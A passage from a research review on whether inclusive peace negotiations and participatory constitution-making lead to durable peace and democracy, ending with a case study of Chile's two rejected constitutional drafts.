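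She tested the idea on 82 agreements from 40 conflicts, and measured peace among the signatories separately from peace in the conflict as a whole. In Colombia, for example, the government signed an agreement in 1991 with a guerrilla group called the EPL. Peace between them lasted thirteen years, but overall peace broke down at once because two larger groups, the FARC and the ELN, went on fighting.

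| Comparison | Whose peace | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements that left out a rebel group, against those that included all | The signatories' | 0.75 (not significant) |
| The same agreements | Everyone's in the conflict | 1.84 |
| Rebel groups that had not signed, against those that had | Between that group and the government | 2.00 |
| Signatories while an excluded group was fighting, against other signatories | The signatories' | 1.05 (not significant) |

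Leaving out a rebel group was associated with an 84 per cent higher risk of renewed fighting in the conflict as a whole, apparently because the excluded groups kept fighting, not because the signatories resumed fighting each other. Nilsson estimated that peace would typically last about eight years for a group that signed and two years for one that did not, though she called these figures indicative only.

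Nilsson's two most interesting findings were not statistically significant, meaning they could plausibly have arisen by chance, and they are weaker than they look. The first row is based on 29 breakdowns among signatories, and her published statistics for it are compatible with anything from a risk 60 per cent lower to one almost 40 per cent higher. The range for the last row is wider still and includes a risk more than twice as high. She found no sign that fighting by outsiders spreads to the signatories, but she could easily have missed it with her data. The 84 per cent result also lost its significance when she controlled for the number of parties in a different way.

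The study also includes only agreements that the signatories thought worth signing. In the oil example, A and B sign without C only if they judge that the deal can survive C's opposition. If C is so dangerous that they never sign, the negotiation does not enter the data. Nilsson acknowledges this and suggests studying the earlier stage of bargaining. Her results support signing with whoever is willing when the alternative is no agreement. In the Philippines, for example, the Moro National Liberation Front kept to its 1996 agreement although two other groups fought on. The results don't show that it is safe to leave out a group that would have taken part.

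### Women who signed

*Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace* (Krause, Krause and Bränfors, 2018) covers 82 agreements from 42 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2011. The researchers checked the signatories' names and recorded whether any woman had signed for the government, the rebels or civil society. They did not count women who signed for foreign governments or international organisations.

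The estimated risk of renewed war was 90 to 95 per cent lower when a woman had signed the agreement (hazard ratios of 0.05 to 0.10, depending on which other factors were included). Before adjustment for other factors, the probability of peace lasting twenty years was about 70 per cent for agreements signed by a woman and 25 per cent for the rest.

An effect that large is somewhat suspect, and the evidence for it is thin. Krause and colleagues found women's signatures on 13 agreements, which came from only six peace processes. Several were partial agreements, steps toward a final one, so the 13 do not count as independent successes.

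| Peace process | Whom the women represented | UN peacekeepers | Text provided for civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, 1992 | Rebels | Yes | Yes |
| Guatemala, 1996 | Rebels and government | No | Yes |
| Northern Ireland, 1998 | Women's Coalition and government | No | Yes |
| Papua New Guinea, 2001 | Civil society | No | Yes |
| DR Congo, 2003 | Civil society | Yes | Yes |
| Liberia, 2003 | Civil society | Yes | Yes |

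With six processes, each one accounts for almost 17 percentage points of the success rate, so a judgment about a single country can change the overall finding. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, armed groups kept fighting in the east after 2003. Whether that counts as a breakdown depends on whether a researcher treats the fighting as part of the old conflict or as a new one.

The six processes are more likely to have had other advantages than to have been lucky. If each agreement had had only a 25 per cent chance of lasting, like the others, the chance of four or more lasting would have been about 4 per cent. All six texts provided for civil society, and all but the Congolese one were comprehensive agreements, in which the main parties dealt with the main issues. Krause and colleagues adjusted for many such factors, but six processes don't vary enough for the adjustments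 to do much, and no model could use more than 67 of the agreements.

Krause and colleagues reply that women got in by different routes, through rebel movements, governments or civil society, which makes a single hidden cause less likely. This is reasonable, but there could still have been a different hidden cause in each of the six cases. In Northern Ireland, for example, both armies doubted that they could win, and in Liberia a mass movement for peace was already pressing the warring parties. Krause and colleagues concede that they can't fully exclude selection bias and had too few cases to test for it formally.

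They also suggest that women's signatures might help because female negotiators kept in touch with women's organisations outside the talks, which gave them information and proposals and later pressed the parties to carry out the agreement. In Liberia, the best example, women activists sat outside the hall with placards, barricaded the negotiators in when the talks stalled, and later travelled to disarmament camps to persuade fighters to hand over their weapons. In Papua New Guinea, however, the only woman delegate, Ruby Miringka, was close to women's groups but had little influence on the content of the agreement.

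Agreements with at least one female signatory also tended to be implemented more fully, but the evidence again comes from few cases. Of 34 comprehensive agreements, only five had a woman's signature. After ten years, the typical agreement among those five had achieved 89 per cent implementation, against 77 per cent for the other 29.

### The missing civil society effect

Krause and colleagues also recorded whether each agreement provided for the inclusion of civil society, which allows a rough check on Nilsson's 64 per cent. The hazard ratio for such provisions was 0.90, which was not significant. When they included nearly all their other factors at once, agreements with these provisions did significantly worse than the rest, but there was no significant difference when they left out women's signatures.

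This doesn't refute Nilsson, because Krause and colleagues counted even general calls for inclusion, covered seven more years, and treated fighting by groups that had not signed as a breakdown. Their estimate is also imprecise enough to fit a risk anywhere from 60 per cent lower to twice as high. But an effect that disappears when the definition changes slightly is a poor basis for telling mediators what to expect.

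With provisions for women, too, there is a gap between what an agreement contains and who took part in negotiating it. Some agreements set quotas or reserve a number of places for women in elected or other bodies. Krause and colleagues found that these provisions had no benefit for peace. The estimate pointed toward a worse outcome, with a ratio of 1.68, but was not statistically significant. They cite research by the legal scholar Christine Bell suggesting that agreements with the fullest references to women often repeatedly fail to be implemented, because foreign sponsors wrote much of the text and the warring parties agreed on little.

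UN reports regularly count how many new agreements mention women or gender, but those counts don't measure whether women took part in the talks. A mediator can add a paragraph on women's rights to an agreement that only men negotiated. *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024) likewise reviews research on gender as one of the subjects an agreement may cover, alongside elections and humanitarian aid. *Women's participation and gender provisions in peacemaking* (Sapiano and Kielhold, 2026) reports that women's presence in the talks has declined in recent years.

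Results also depend heavily on how researchers define participation. An earlier analysis by Laurel Stone, which Krause and colleagues discuss, included women who were negotiators, mediators or witnesses as well as signatories, and had mixed results. Counting only signatories picks out women who probably had some influence, but it may also pick out processes in which powerful men had already accepted them.

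### Which forms of involvement matter

Civil society can take part in several of the seven ways Paffenholz distinguished, from direct representation to mass action. Cuhadar and Druckman (2024), in *Let the people speak!*, compared these forms of involvement across 50 peace agreements. Earlier work on the same agreements had shown that procedural justice, meaning how fairly the negotiators treated one another, was a key predictor of durable peace. Cuhadar and Druckman started with procedural justice and added the forms of civil society involvement step by step to see whether any of them improved the prediction.

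Of the kinds of civil society involvement compared, only inclusive commissions worked. Cuhadar and Druckman suggest that this is because commissions keep civil society involved after the agreement is signed, when other kinds of involvement tend to end.

A seat at the negotiations may still help, despite this result. Procedural justice usually includes fair representation, so a model that enters it first attributes to it part of any effect of having a seat. Variables entered later can explain only the remaining variation. With 50 cases, a modest benefit from consultations or observers could also go undetected.

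Commissions may also be partly a result of peace, since a country that goes back to war within months never gets a working commission, while one that stays at peace has years to run several. *Rebel group legitimacy, ideology and durable peace*, a related study, found that durable peace, procedural justice and inclusive commissions tend to occur together, but that pattern would appear whichever came first.

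### Influence and numbers

Paffenholz and more than 30 researchers wrote detailed case studies of 40 peace and constitutional negotiations between 1990 and 2013, including some that failed to produce an agreement, and judged how much influence the additional participants had in each. The parties reached agreements and carried them out much more often when these participants could shape the content. The number of participants mattered less. All the successful cases combined several forms of involvement.

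In Kenya in 2008, three consultative civil society forums, one of them for women only, won most of what they asked for without a delegation at the talks. They gave short, specific recommendations to the mediators and negotiators, issued public statements and lobbied foreign governments. Graça Machel, a member of the African Union's mediation team, had pressed the women to settle their differences first.

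Dudouet's *Nonviolent Action and Transitions to Democracy* examined countries where a nonviolent campaign had led to a political transition. It similarly found that including grassroots groups in talks is unlikely to promote democracy without suitable selection methods and rules of procedure, and a balance of power among the participants.

Paffenholz's project also examines how inclusion affects the chance of reaching an agreement, which studies of signed agreements can't do. Suppose 100 closed negotiations produce 60 agreements, of which 30 last, and 100 open ones produce 40 agreements, of which 28 last. The closed negotiations produce slightly more lasting settlements, because more of them end in an agreement. But a researcher who looks only at agreements will find that 70 per cent of the open ones lasted, compared with 50 per cent of the closed ones, and conclude that inclusion works.

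In the 40 cases, broad inclusion did not seem to prevent agreement. Paffenholz reports only one case in which many additional participants had significant influence and the talks failed. This is some evidence against the fear that more participants mean deadlock, but her brief doesn't give the total number of cases in which many additional participants had significant influence, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it.

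Influence is also harder to measure than whether a group signed the agreement. Researchers who know how a negotiation ended may see more influence in the successful ones. Leaders who want a settlement are also more likely to let others shape it, so measures of influence are at least as prone to selection effects as measures of whether a group had a seat at the talks.

### Yemen's National Dialogue

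Of these processes, Yemen's has the best claim to being both broad and carefully designed, but it ended in war. It grew out of the 2011 uprising. The Gulf states brokered a deal under which President Ali Abdullah Saleh gave up his office in return for immunity. He stayed in the country and kept his hold on the General People's Congress, including its 112 delegates to the national dialogue. His deputy, Abd Rabbuh Mansur Hadi, succeeded him and presided over the dialogue, which ran from March 2013 to January 2014.

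The quotas for the South, women and young people could overlap, so a young woman from Aden counted toward all three. The quotas guaranteed these groups seats but could not ensure that the delegates represented anyone. Most factions of the Southern Movement, which wanted autonomy or independence, boycotted the dialogue, and a prominent southern leader who had joined walked out before it ended. Although southerners got half the seats, many people in the South did not regard the outcome as theirs.

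The Houthis took part in the dialogue, although the government had fought six rounds of war against them between 2004 and 2010. Gunmen murdered two of their delegates, the second on his way to a closing session in January 2014. Taking part evidently did not protect them, and it gave them no say over the decision they cared about most.

That decision was how to draw the map of federal regions. Hadi's small committee settled it in February, after the dialogue had closed, and the 565 delegates never voted on it. The map put the Houthis' home province of Saada and the area around the capital in one region, which had no coast and few resources.

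The Houthis advanced on the capital, Sanaa, during 2014 and captured it in September. Army units loyal to Saleh, their former enemy, helped them, and they exploited public anger at a sharp rise in fuel prices. In January 2015 they abducted Hadi's chief of staff, who was on his way to present a draft constitution based on the six regions. Hadi fled, and in March a Saudi-led coalition began bombing.

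Paffenholz's explanation, that hostile elites and regional powers destroyed the process, fits the events well. Saleh had a large delegation and still preferred to overturn the transition, and no allocation of seats in the dialogue could have reconciled Saudi Arabia with Iran. A fairer federal map might have removed one grievance, but the Houthis were already gaining territory in the north during the dialogue and might have continued anyway.

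Yemen is strong evidence that broad participation is not enough. It is weaker evidence that participation does no good, because the most damaging decision had the fewest participants. But almost every large negotiation leaves some important decision to a few people, so after a failure critics can usually find one and say that the process wasn't really inclusive. Researchers can test the claim that influence matters only if they measure influence before they know the outcome.

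### Resistance to inclusion

Yemen's leaders let people into the talks and then made decisions without them, which is common. In her report for USIP, Cuhadar identified 85 incidents of resistance to inclusion in 30 negotiations. She recorded who resisted, whom they wanted to exclude, and when, how and why they resisted. Most of the resistance came from political elites, followed by groups in society and rebels. It ranged from quiet evasion to open refusal and coercion.

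Cuhadar distinguishes between resistance that comes from political rivalry and resistance that protects a dominant social group's position. The first kind was overcome during the peace processes in Tajikistan and the Indonesian province of Aceh, and she thinks the right incentives can often persuade rival politicians to share power. In Guatemala and Nepal, where a widely held ideology justified keeping some people at the bottom of society, resistance lasted longer and disrupted what came after the talks.

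She also describes symbolic inclusion, in which a government agrees to a broad process and then blocks whatever threatens its privileges. Such a process is easy to set up because privileged groups don't object until the participants start to gain real power. Calm, well-attended talks are therefore not necessarily a good sign, and open resistance may show that inclusion is having some effect.

Cuhadar's data could help with selection effects, since a record of who resisted gives some indication of how willing the leaders were. But leaders resist openly only when somebody is trying to get in. If they can keep everyone out without an argument, there is no incident to record, so the most hostile governments may look the least resistant. Cuhadar wrote that the reasons for the correlation between inclusion and lasting peace remain elusive.

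### Why some talks are open and others closed

Paffenholz found that warring parties and mediators usually widened talks for practical reasons rather than on principle: to gain legitimacy, win public support or bring in the supporters of hardliners. Women were the exception, joining only after concerted efforts by women themselves and their foreign supporters.

*Pushing the doors open*, by Desirée Nilsson and Isak Svensson, was the first large statistical analysis of what leads to inclusion. Using monthly data from Africa and the Americas, they found that civil society protests made unarmed groups more likely to take part in the talks, but civil society efforts to promote dialogue did not. Limdal's *Civil society protests and inclusive peace talks*, written for mediators, presents similar findings from data that also cover the Middle East.

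This makes it hard for studies of durability to isolate the effect of inclusion. A researcher would want something that opens the talks but has no other influence on whether peace lasts, and protest doesn't meet that condition. Large crowds may convince both armies that the public will no longer tolerate the war, which would make peace last longer whether or not the protesters' leaders got seats. Liberia's women, for example, could have had much of their effect from outside the talks. If so, the statistics would count the movement's effect as an effect of inclusion.

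The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Protests succeed when a government is weak, and a settlement signed by a weak government may be fragile. Nilsson and Svensson open their article with Sudan, where a protest movement helped to bring down Omar al-Bashir in 2019 and a peace agreement followed in 2020. The army seized power in October 2021, and in April 2023, a few months after the article appeared, it went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group with which it had shared power.

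Sudan also shows how hard these categories are to apply. The article describes one of the parties to the 2020 agreement, the Sudan Revolutionary Front, as an alliance of civil society organisations, though its main members were armed movements. A few such decisions could matter in a dataset that depends on six processes, though they may not in a large one.

Elfversson and Nilsson (2022), in *The pursuit of inclusion*, asked why civil society took part in some local peace processes between communities in Kenya and not in others. They noted that researchers had a very limited understanding of this question. Without a better answer, no one can say how much of the benefit is due to inclusion itself.

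### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has paid more attention to the details of institutions. IPSA's *IPSR Special Issue* (2025), a collection of articles on commissions in peace processes, concludes that a commission's success depends on its membership, its mandate and how it operates in practice. One article, by Cuhadar and Druckman, compares Liberia's peace processes of 1990 to 1996 with its 2003 process. Geography and much of society stay the same in a comparison of two periods in one country, unlike in a comparison of Liberia with Northern Ireland. Some differences remain, since Liberians had been through another war by 2003.

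Adhikari (2025) and three colleagues studied local agreements, which are becoming more common as comprehensive settlements become rare. *Beyond Comprehensive Peace Agreements* tested whether civil society's participation made liberal values more likely to appear in the text of agreements from 1990 to 2024. Preliminary results suggested that it did. This is evidence that participants affect what an agreement contains, though those who invite civil society may also be more willing to accept such language. The results do not cover how long the agreements lasted.

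In *Impact of civil society on peace agreements*, a review of the whole field, Nilsson (2026) lists the causes of inclusion among the subjects that still need more research. She also wants theories of wartime bargaining to include civil society, which most leave out. Future tests may have few new cases to draw on. According to *Where have all the peace agreements gone?* (Svensson 2026), mediation has become less effective and warring parties now reach fewer peace agreements.

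## What comparisons of constitution-making found, and Chile's two drafts

Studies of peace agreements have only a few dozen cases to work with, but countries have adopted well over a hundred new constitutions since the 1970s, which makes statistical comparison easier. Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Some measure how long a constitution stays in force. Others measure whether the country becomes more democratic, whether its government respects the rights it has promised, or whether citizens' proposals get into the text. The kind of participation that seems to matter depends a good deal on the measure used.

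### How long constitutions last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied two centuries of constitutions in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and estimated that a typical one lasts about 19 years. They also concluded from tests on 935 cases that more participatory processes help constitutions survive, because such processes can give people a shared identity and "invite participants to invest in the bargain".

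There are no good records of who took part in writing hundreds of older constitutions, so *When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) measures inclusion indirectly, by whether foreigners occupied the country during the drafting and whether it was becoming democratic at the time. Neither is strong evidence of whom the convenor invited. West Germany and Japan both adopted constitutions under occupation in the 1940s, and both are still in force.

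A constitution's durability isn't necessarily a good sign either, as Togo's showed. Chile's military dictatorship wrote the 1980 constitution without an elected assembly, and it is still in force after two failed attempts to replace it.

### Public participation in drafting

Eisenstadt and colleagues studied whether new constitutions made countries more democratic, using 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. By their summary count, democracy rose after 62 of them and fell or stayed the same after 70. The count depends heavily on the democracy index used. On Polity, which rates countries from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), democracy rose after 73 constitutions and did not rise after 45. On the Unified Democracy Score, which combines several indices, it rose after 51 and did not rise after 72.

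To explain the difference, they divided each process into drafting, debate and ratification, and scored participation at each stage from 0 to 2. Morocco's drafting in 2011 scored 0 because a few people wrote the text in private. Paraguay's in 1992 got a middle score because voters elected the drafters but elites manipulated the choice of candidates. Ecuador's in 2008 scored 2 for extensive indigenous input. The average total was 2.5 out of 6. Countries that scored 0 at every stage had an average Polity score of −3.2, and those that scored 2 at every stage had an average of +5.3.

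When they tested the stages separately, only drafting made a significant difference. A drafting score of 2 rather than 0 was associated with a Polity score about 2.2 points higher in the first three years and about 3 points higher later in the decade. Democracy improved in 82 per cent of the countries with the top score for drafting, compared with 45 per cent of those where the public had a large part only in debate and ratification.

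They presented this as an answer to the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who had said there was not "a scintilla of evidence" that popular participation made constitutions more durable or more democratic. The result also contradicts Elster, who thought a vote on the finished text mattered more than citizens' input into the drafting.

The evidence is thinner than the total of 138 constitutions suggests, because only 17 got the top score for public participation in drafting. In about ten of those, the public took part mainly by electing a special body to write the text. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in the working-paper version of *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, object that this is representation, not direct participation. Sweden, Finland, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic all adopted constitutions drafted by elected politicians, with no direct involvement of citizens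 at any stage. If such cases count as participatory, the result may reflect the role of elected representatives rather than direct participation by the public.

Democratisation may also cause participation, rather than result from it. Greece has one of the largest improvements in the data, at 12.6 points on the Polity scale. But the Greek military regime collapsed in July 1974, almost a year before the new constitution took effect, so most of that gain can't be due to how Greeks wrote the text.

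Eisenstadt and colleagues tried several ways of dealing with this. They adjusted for how democratic each country had been, and found that participation seemed to matter even more in countries that had not been democracies. They also used major national strikes to isolate the effect of participation, assuming that strikes influence democracy only through the constitution-making process. This method has the same weakness as using protests to study peace talks, because a general strike can bring down a dictator whatever happens to the constitution.

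### Organised groups or individual citizens

Two of the three researchers, Eisenstadt and Maboudi, later expanded the data to 195 constitutions over about 40 years. *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019) separated public participation from the inclusion of groups, which the earlier scores had combined. It counted a process as fully inclusive only if all the major organised groups took part. When they considered both, the inclusion of groups was associated with improvements in democracy, but participation by itself was not.

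Participation and inclusion often diverge. In the coding of these 195 constitutions, Portugal's of 1976 scores 2 out of 6 for participation but 6 out of 6 for inclusion. Portuguese voters elected an assembly in which every major party had seats, and the assembly then drafted and approved the constitution itself.

Eisenstadt and Maboudi describe three highly participatory processes that failed:

- In Iceland, members of the public commented online on each draft of a constitution from 2011. Voters backed the text in an advisory referendum, but parliament never adopted it.
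- In Egypt, thousands of people sent in comments on the constitution of 2012. Most of the secular and Christian members had left the drafting assembly by the end. The army suspended the constitution about six months after it took effect.
- In Chile, thousands took part in local meetings about a new constitution in 2016, but the parties in Congress never agreed on a draft.

They contrast these cases with Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014, where the main political forces took part, the public was less involved, and democracy improved. In each failure, consultation left out or bypassed somebody who could stop the project: the parliament in Iceland, the army and the secular parties in Egypt, and the right in Chile.

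Eisenstadt and Maboudi go too far when they conclude that participation without inclusion is "doomed to failure". They chose their three cases because the processes had failed, so the cases can't show how often such processes succeed. Their finding also leaves a role for participation. They think the best process is one in which organised groups represent individual citizens' views in the negotiation, since someone has to argue for a proposal after the person who submitted it is no longer involved. *Three Fallacies Undermining Participatory Constitution Making* makes a similar point about Iceland and Chile, and warns against expecting direct participation to replace representatives.

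### Agreement among rival parties

Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer argued in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (2021) that new constitutions strengthen liberal democracy when rival parties with different supporters have to agree on them. By liberal democracy they mean free elections together with courts and legislatures that can restrain the government, and civil liberties that people can actually use. A party that might lose the next election wants those protections for itself, so if no party can write the constitution alone, the text is likely to contain them.

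Their data cover constitutions that countries adopted or put into effect under democracy between 1900 and 2015. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups improved instead of where they ended up. Suppose that, on a 0-to-100 scale of liberal democracy, the average rises from 50 to 62 in countries where rivals agreed on the constitution, and from 40 to 47 in countries where one side wrote it alone. The first group improved by 12 points and the second by 7, so the estimated effect of the agreement is 5 points. The other 10 points of the final 15-point gap existed beforehand.

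According to the *Online Appendix to “Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy”*, the study covered up to ten years before each process began and ten years after the constitution took effect. Some countries replaced their constitutions so quickly that the years after one overlapped with the years before the next, and the study divided the overlapping years between the two by a fixed rule.

This method removes any advantage that stays constant over the period, such as a long tradition of independent courts, but it doesn't correct for trends that already differed between countries. If rivals tend to agree in countries where politics is already becoming less hostile, those countries would probably have improved faster than the others even without an agreement. Some of the 5 points in the example would then be due to the earlier trend.

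They found support for their argument. They expected the effect to be larger in the first years because the parties that made the bargain are still there and similar in strength, so none can break the rules without risking retaliation. Later, one party may win a big enough majority to ignore the limits it accepted, or a newcomer who never agreed to those limits may take power.

This has since happened in Tunisia, one of Eisenstadt and Maboudi's two best examples of inclusion. The assembly approved the 2014 constitution by 200 votes out of 216, after secular and Islamist parties had made large concessions to each other. Kais Saied, a law professor who belonged to none of those parties, won the presidency in 2019. He suspended parliament in 2021, and in 2022 he replaced the constitution with one of his own, which voters approved on a turnout of about 30 per cent.

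The two research teams disagree partly because of which countries they studied. Eisenstadt and colleagues included dictatorships, where a country can gain more than ten points on the Polity scale by holding its first free election. A companion article, *Constitution Making and Liberal Democracy*, is explicitly about deepening an existing electoral democracy. Citizens in the streets may well help end a dictatorship but have little influence on whether an elected president obeys the courts ten years later.

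### Promises, texts and compliance

Governments often ignore the rights in their own constitutions, so some researchers measure compliance directly. Schnelle (2026, *European Journal of Political Economy*) tested whether governments respected constitutional rights more after an inclusive process, which brought in rival parties, or a participatory one, which involved the public. He found that inclusion across party lines was the main source of improvement and that public participation mattered less than people expected. He attributes this to rival parties creating courts and other institutions that check the government, which help citizens recognise a violation and act against it together.

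He used two methods to make the comparison fairer. Inverse propensity scoring estimates how likely each country was to have an inclusive process, given its other characteristics, and gives more weight to countries whose actual process was unlikely, such as a poor and divided country that nevertheless brought its rivals together. Entropy balancing adjusts the weights until countries with and without inclusive processes have the same averages on the chosen characteristics. Both methods can adjust only for characteristics that have been measured, and no dataset records whether leaders intended to comply.

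The result is nearly reversed when the outcome measured is the constitution's text. Across the same 195 constitutions that Eisenstadt and Maboudi used, greater public participation went with more democratic provisions, while the inclusion of groups made no significant difference to the content. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer suggest that participation may be linked to these provisions because drafters who need to win a referendum have an incentive to promise more rights, which almost all voters like. But the referendum does not make later governments honour those rights. Voters may also accept a stronger president in return, particularly during a crisis, and the few existing tests found no link between referendums and tighter limits on presidents.

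In an older comparison of constitutions from 1975 to 2002, the political scientist Jennifer Widner found no correlation between public consultation and better protection of political rights. This fits Schnelle's result better than it fits the 2015 result.

Participation might still improve the text by giving drafters good ideas, but there is little sign that it often does. Alexander Hudson traced proposals from the public in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland, and found that they rarely changed the text (*The Veil of Participation*, 2021). He attributes this mainly to strong political parties, which settle the text among themselves and don't want to reopen a bargain to include a citizen's proposal. The public had more influence in Iceland, where the council's 25 members had been elected as individuals, and nearly a tenth of the proposals led to a change.

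A participatory process can coincide with a more democratic constitution even when hardly any public submissions affect the text. Drafters may write with the referendum in mind, or the leaders who invite submissions may also favour generous rights.

### Chile's convention of 2021–22

Like the studies of signed peace agreements, these datasets leave out failures, in this case drafts that voters rejected. Such rejections are rare; *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, by Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez, puts the success rate of referendums on replacing a constitution at about 96 per cent. Chileans rejected two drafts, written by very different bodies, in sixteen months.

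In October 2019 a small rise in metro fares set off huge protests in Chile about inequality, pensions, health care and education. Many protesters blamed the 1980 constitution, which had been amended many times but still required very large majorities in Congress to change important policies. After a month of unrest, most parties signed an agreement on a way to replace it, but the Communist Party refused. In October 2020, 78 per cent of voters supported writing a new constitution, and 79 per cent wanted a fully elected convention to do it.

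The parties had little credibility with the protesters, so Congress adopted unusually open rules. Independent candidates could combine into lists and compete with parties on equal terms. The convention would have almost equal numbers of men and women, and 17 of its 155 seats would be reserved for indigenous peoples. Each clause would need the support of two-thirds of the members.

The two-thirds rule was supposed to protect the right, which expected to win at least a third of the seats. It won 37 seats but needed 52 to block a clause. The traditional centre-left parties also did badly, while independents, mostly on the left, won 103 seats. The right took part in every stage of the negotiation, but the others could pass whatever they agreed on without it.

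In May 2022 the convention approved a clause recognising indigenous peoples' property rights over their lands, territories and resources. No right-wing member voted for it, and 47 members voted against it or abstained, only a few short of the number needed to block it. If the right had held 46 per cent of the seats, as it did in Congress, the clause would have failed.

Heiss and Suárez-Cao (2024), in *Constitution-Making in the 21st Century*, report that the convention also planned twelve forms of public participation and involved the public more than any earlier political decision in Chile had. Citizens could propose clauses and speak at hearings. But members had at most a year, and they spent the first months arguing about procedure. They consulted indigenous communities only two months before the end, and few people responded. A planned referendum on disputed clauses never took place,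 because Congress did not pass the reform needed to hold it.

The draft declared Chile a plurinational state, meaning one that contains several nations, and gave indigenous peoples their own courts. It included a right to abortion and many new social rights, and replaced the Senate with a weaker Chamber of the Regions. On 4 September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected it.

### The council of 2023

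Party leaders took the defeat as a vote for moderation and designed the next attempt so that they would keep control of it. They agreed in advance on twelve principles, including that Chile would remain a unitary state with a two-chamber parliament. Congress appointed a commission of 24 experts to write a first draft and a committee of 14 lawyers to rule on whether clauses broke the principles. An elected council could then change the draft by a three-fifths majority.

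The new rules did not allow lists of independents. The number of indigenous seats depended on how many people voted for indigenous candidates, and only one indigenous candidate was elected. The rules still required equal numbers of men and women because, according to research that Heiss and Suárez-Cao cite, this posed the least threat to party leaders' control. The leaders apparently found it easier to share seats with women from their own parties than with outsiders.

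The election of May 2023 produced the opposite of what the convention's opponents had complained about. The Republican Party, a far-right party founded in 2019, won 23 seats, the traditional right won 11, the left won 16, and Chile's centrist parties won none.

| | Convention, 2021–22 | Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 155 | 51 |
| Indigenous seats | 17 | 1 |
| Right-wing seats | 37 | 34 |
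| Votes needed to pass a clause | 104 (two-thirds) | 31 (three-fifths) |
| Votes needed to block one | 52 | 21 |
| Seats of the side that could not block | 37 (right) | 16 (left) |
| Limits set in advance | Few | Twelve principles |
| Result of the referendum | 62% against | 56% against |

The Republicans could block changes to the experts' draft alone, and with the traditional right they could rewrite it without any votes from the left. They moved it well to the right. Their text strengthened the protection of the unborn, which critics said could threaten Chile's limited abortion law. It also exempted people's main homes from property tax and called for the rapid expulsion of foreigners who had entered the country illegally. On 17 December 2023, about 56 per cent of voters rejected it.

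### Why voters rejected both drafts

One explanation of the first defeat is that many referendum voters had not taken part in electing the convention. Voting was voluntary in the 2021 convention election, and turnout was 43 per cent, but it was compulsory in the referendum, and turnout rose to 86 per cent. In an online survey of about 3,000 Chileans, 80 per cent of those who had voted only in the referendum rejected the draft or spoiled their ballots, compared with 51 per cent of those who said they had voted both times. Those who actually voted in 2021 may have leaned towards approval, since far more respondents claimed to have voted that year than the official turnout would suggest.

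Compulsory voting probably turned a close result into a heavy defeat. It also made earlier votes a poor guide to who would vote in the referendum. The convention's members had seen 78 per cent of voters vote for a new constitution, and then an election in which the left did much better than it did in the parliamentary vote a few months later. They had little reason to think they needed the right's support. The prospect of a referendum does little to restrain drafters who are wrong about who will vote.

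This explanation does not fit the second draft. Voting was already compulsory when Chileans elected the council, and turnout was about the same as in the referendum seven months later. The right-wing lists had won about 56 per cent of the valid votes in May, but their text won 44 per cent in December. Many people who had voted for these parties, perhaps to protest about crime or the government, evidently did not want the constitution those parties wrote.

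Researchers also disagree about how much the content of the first draft contributed to its defeat. In an experiment within a national survey during the 2022 campaign, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez showed people pairs of imaginary constitutions and asked which they preferred. The texts varied at random on four subjects: whether the state was plurinational, how parliament was organised, who paid for pensions, and whether nature or property came first. On the whole, people did not avoid constitutions that resembled the draft, as would be expected if its content had caused its defeat. Public funding of pensions made a constitution more popular, and the proposed changes to parliament and to the nature of the state made no significant difference. People who planned to vote against the draft were mostly indifferent, although they preferred a unitary state.

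In their other analysis, the best predictor of the vote was a person's attitude to the government of Gabriel Boric, the left-wing president who had taken office in March 2022. A one-unit increase in support for the government was associated with a 56 per cent higher probability of voting for the draft, compared with only 5 per cent for a standard step to the left in ideology. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the two steps aren't of comparable size and left-wing people were more likely to support Boric.

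The experiment is good evidence that most Chileans did not strongly oppose the four things it tested. But the draft was one of the longest constitutions ever written, and the experiment did not test its provisions on abortion or indigenous courts. In other surveys that used direct questions, plurinationality was one of the main objections, and only a fifth of those who rejected the draft supported plurinationality. People may not have cared much about the word until a campaign told them what it could lead to.

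The convention's conduct also put people off. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo (2023), in *Chile's failed constitutional intent*, followed the committee that designed the political system, which they considered one of the most efficient. Its first report contained 95 articles, and the full convention rejected 93 of them. Moderate members had agreed to articles in committee that they expected to vote down later, to eliminate extreme proposals one at a time. This was effective for reaching a two-thirds majority, but it looked chaotic on television. In a survey after the referendum, people who had voted against the draft gave the members' way of working as their main reason.

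They also blame haste, the independents' inexperience, the lack of agreement on what was wrong with the old constitution, and Chileans' deep distrust of politicians. The polls they cite suggest that distrust was there almost from the start. In August 2021, a month after the convention opened, 24 per cent of people had confidence in it, and 22 per cent did the following May.

The second attempt also failed, although it removed several of these possible causes. Parties controlled it, experts wrote the first draft, and the government's opponents led the council, so voters could hardly have rejected its text to punish Boric. Two conditions were the same both times. Chileans distrusted politicians, as they showed in May 2023, when about a fifth of the ballots for the council were blank or spoiled. And one political side could write the text without the other, but then needed the votes of people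 who had supported neither side very firmly.

Two cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, and the two defeats may have had different causes. But distrust alone doesn't seem to explain them fully. Voters in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia also had a low opinion of their parties and still approved new constitutions, although popular presidents were campaigning for approval. Unlike distrust, the composition of the two bodies explains why each draft moved so far towards one side.

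Chile therefore fits the finding that agreement among rivals matters more than public participation, if inclusion means requiring a group's consent, not just giving it seats. The convention included women, indigenous peoples and people from poorer backgrounds to a degree Chile had never seen. Heiss and Suárez-Cao note that this did not win over even most indigenous voters, although support was relatively higher in rural and indigenous areas. Opponents attacked the draft by claiming that indigenous people had too many reserved seats given how few of them had voted. The 17 reserved seats were 11 per cent of the total, slightly below the indigenous share of the population.

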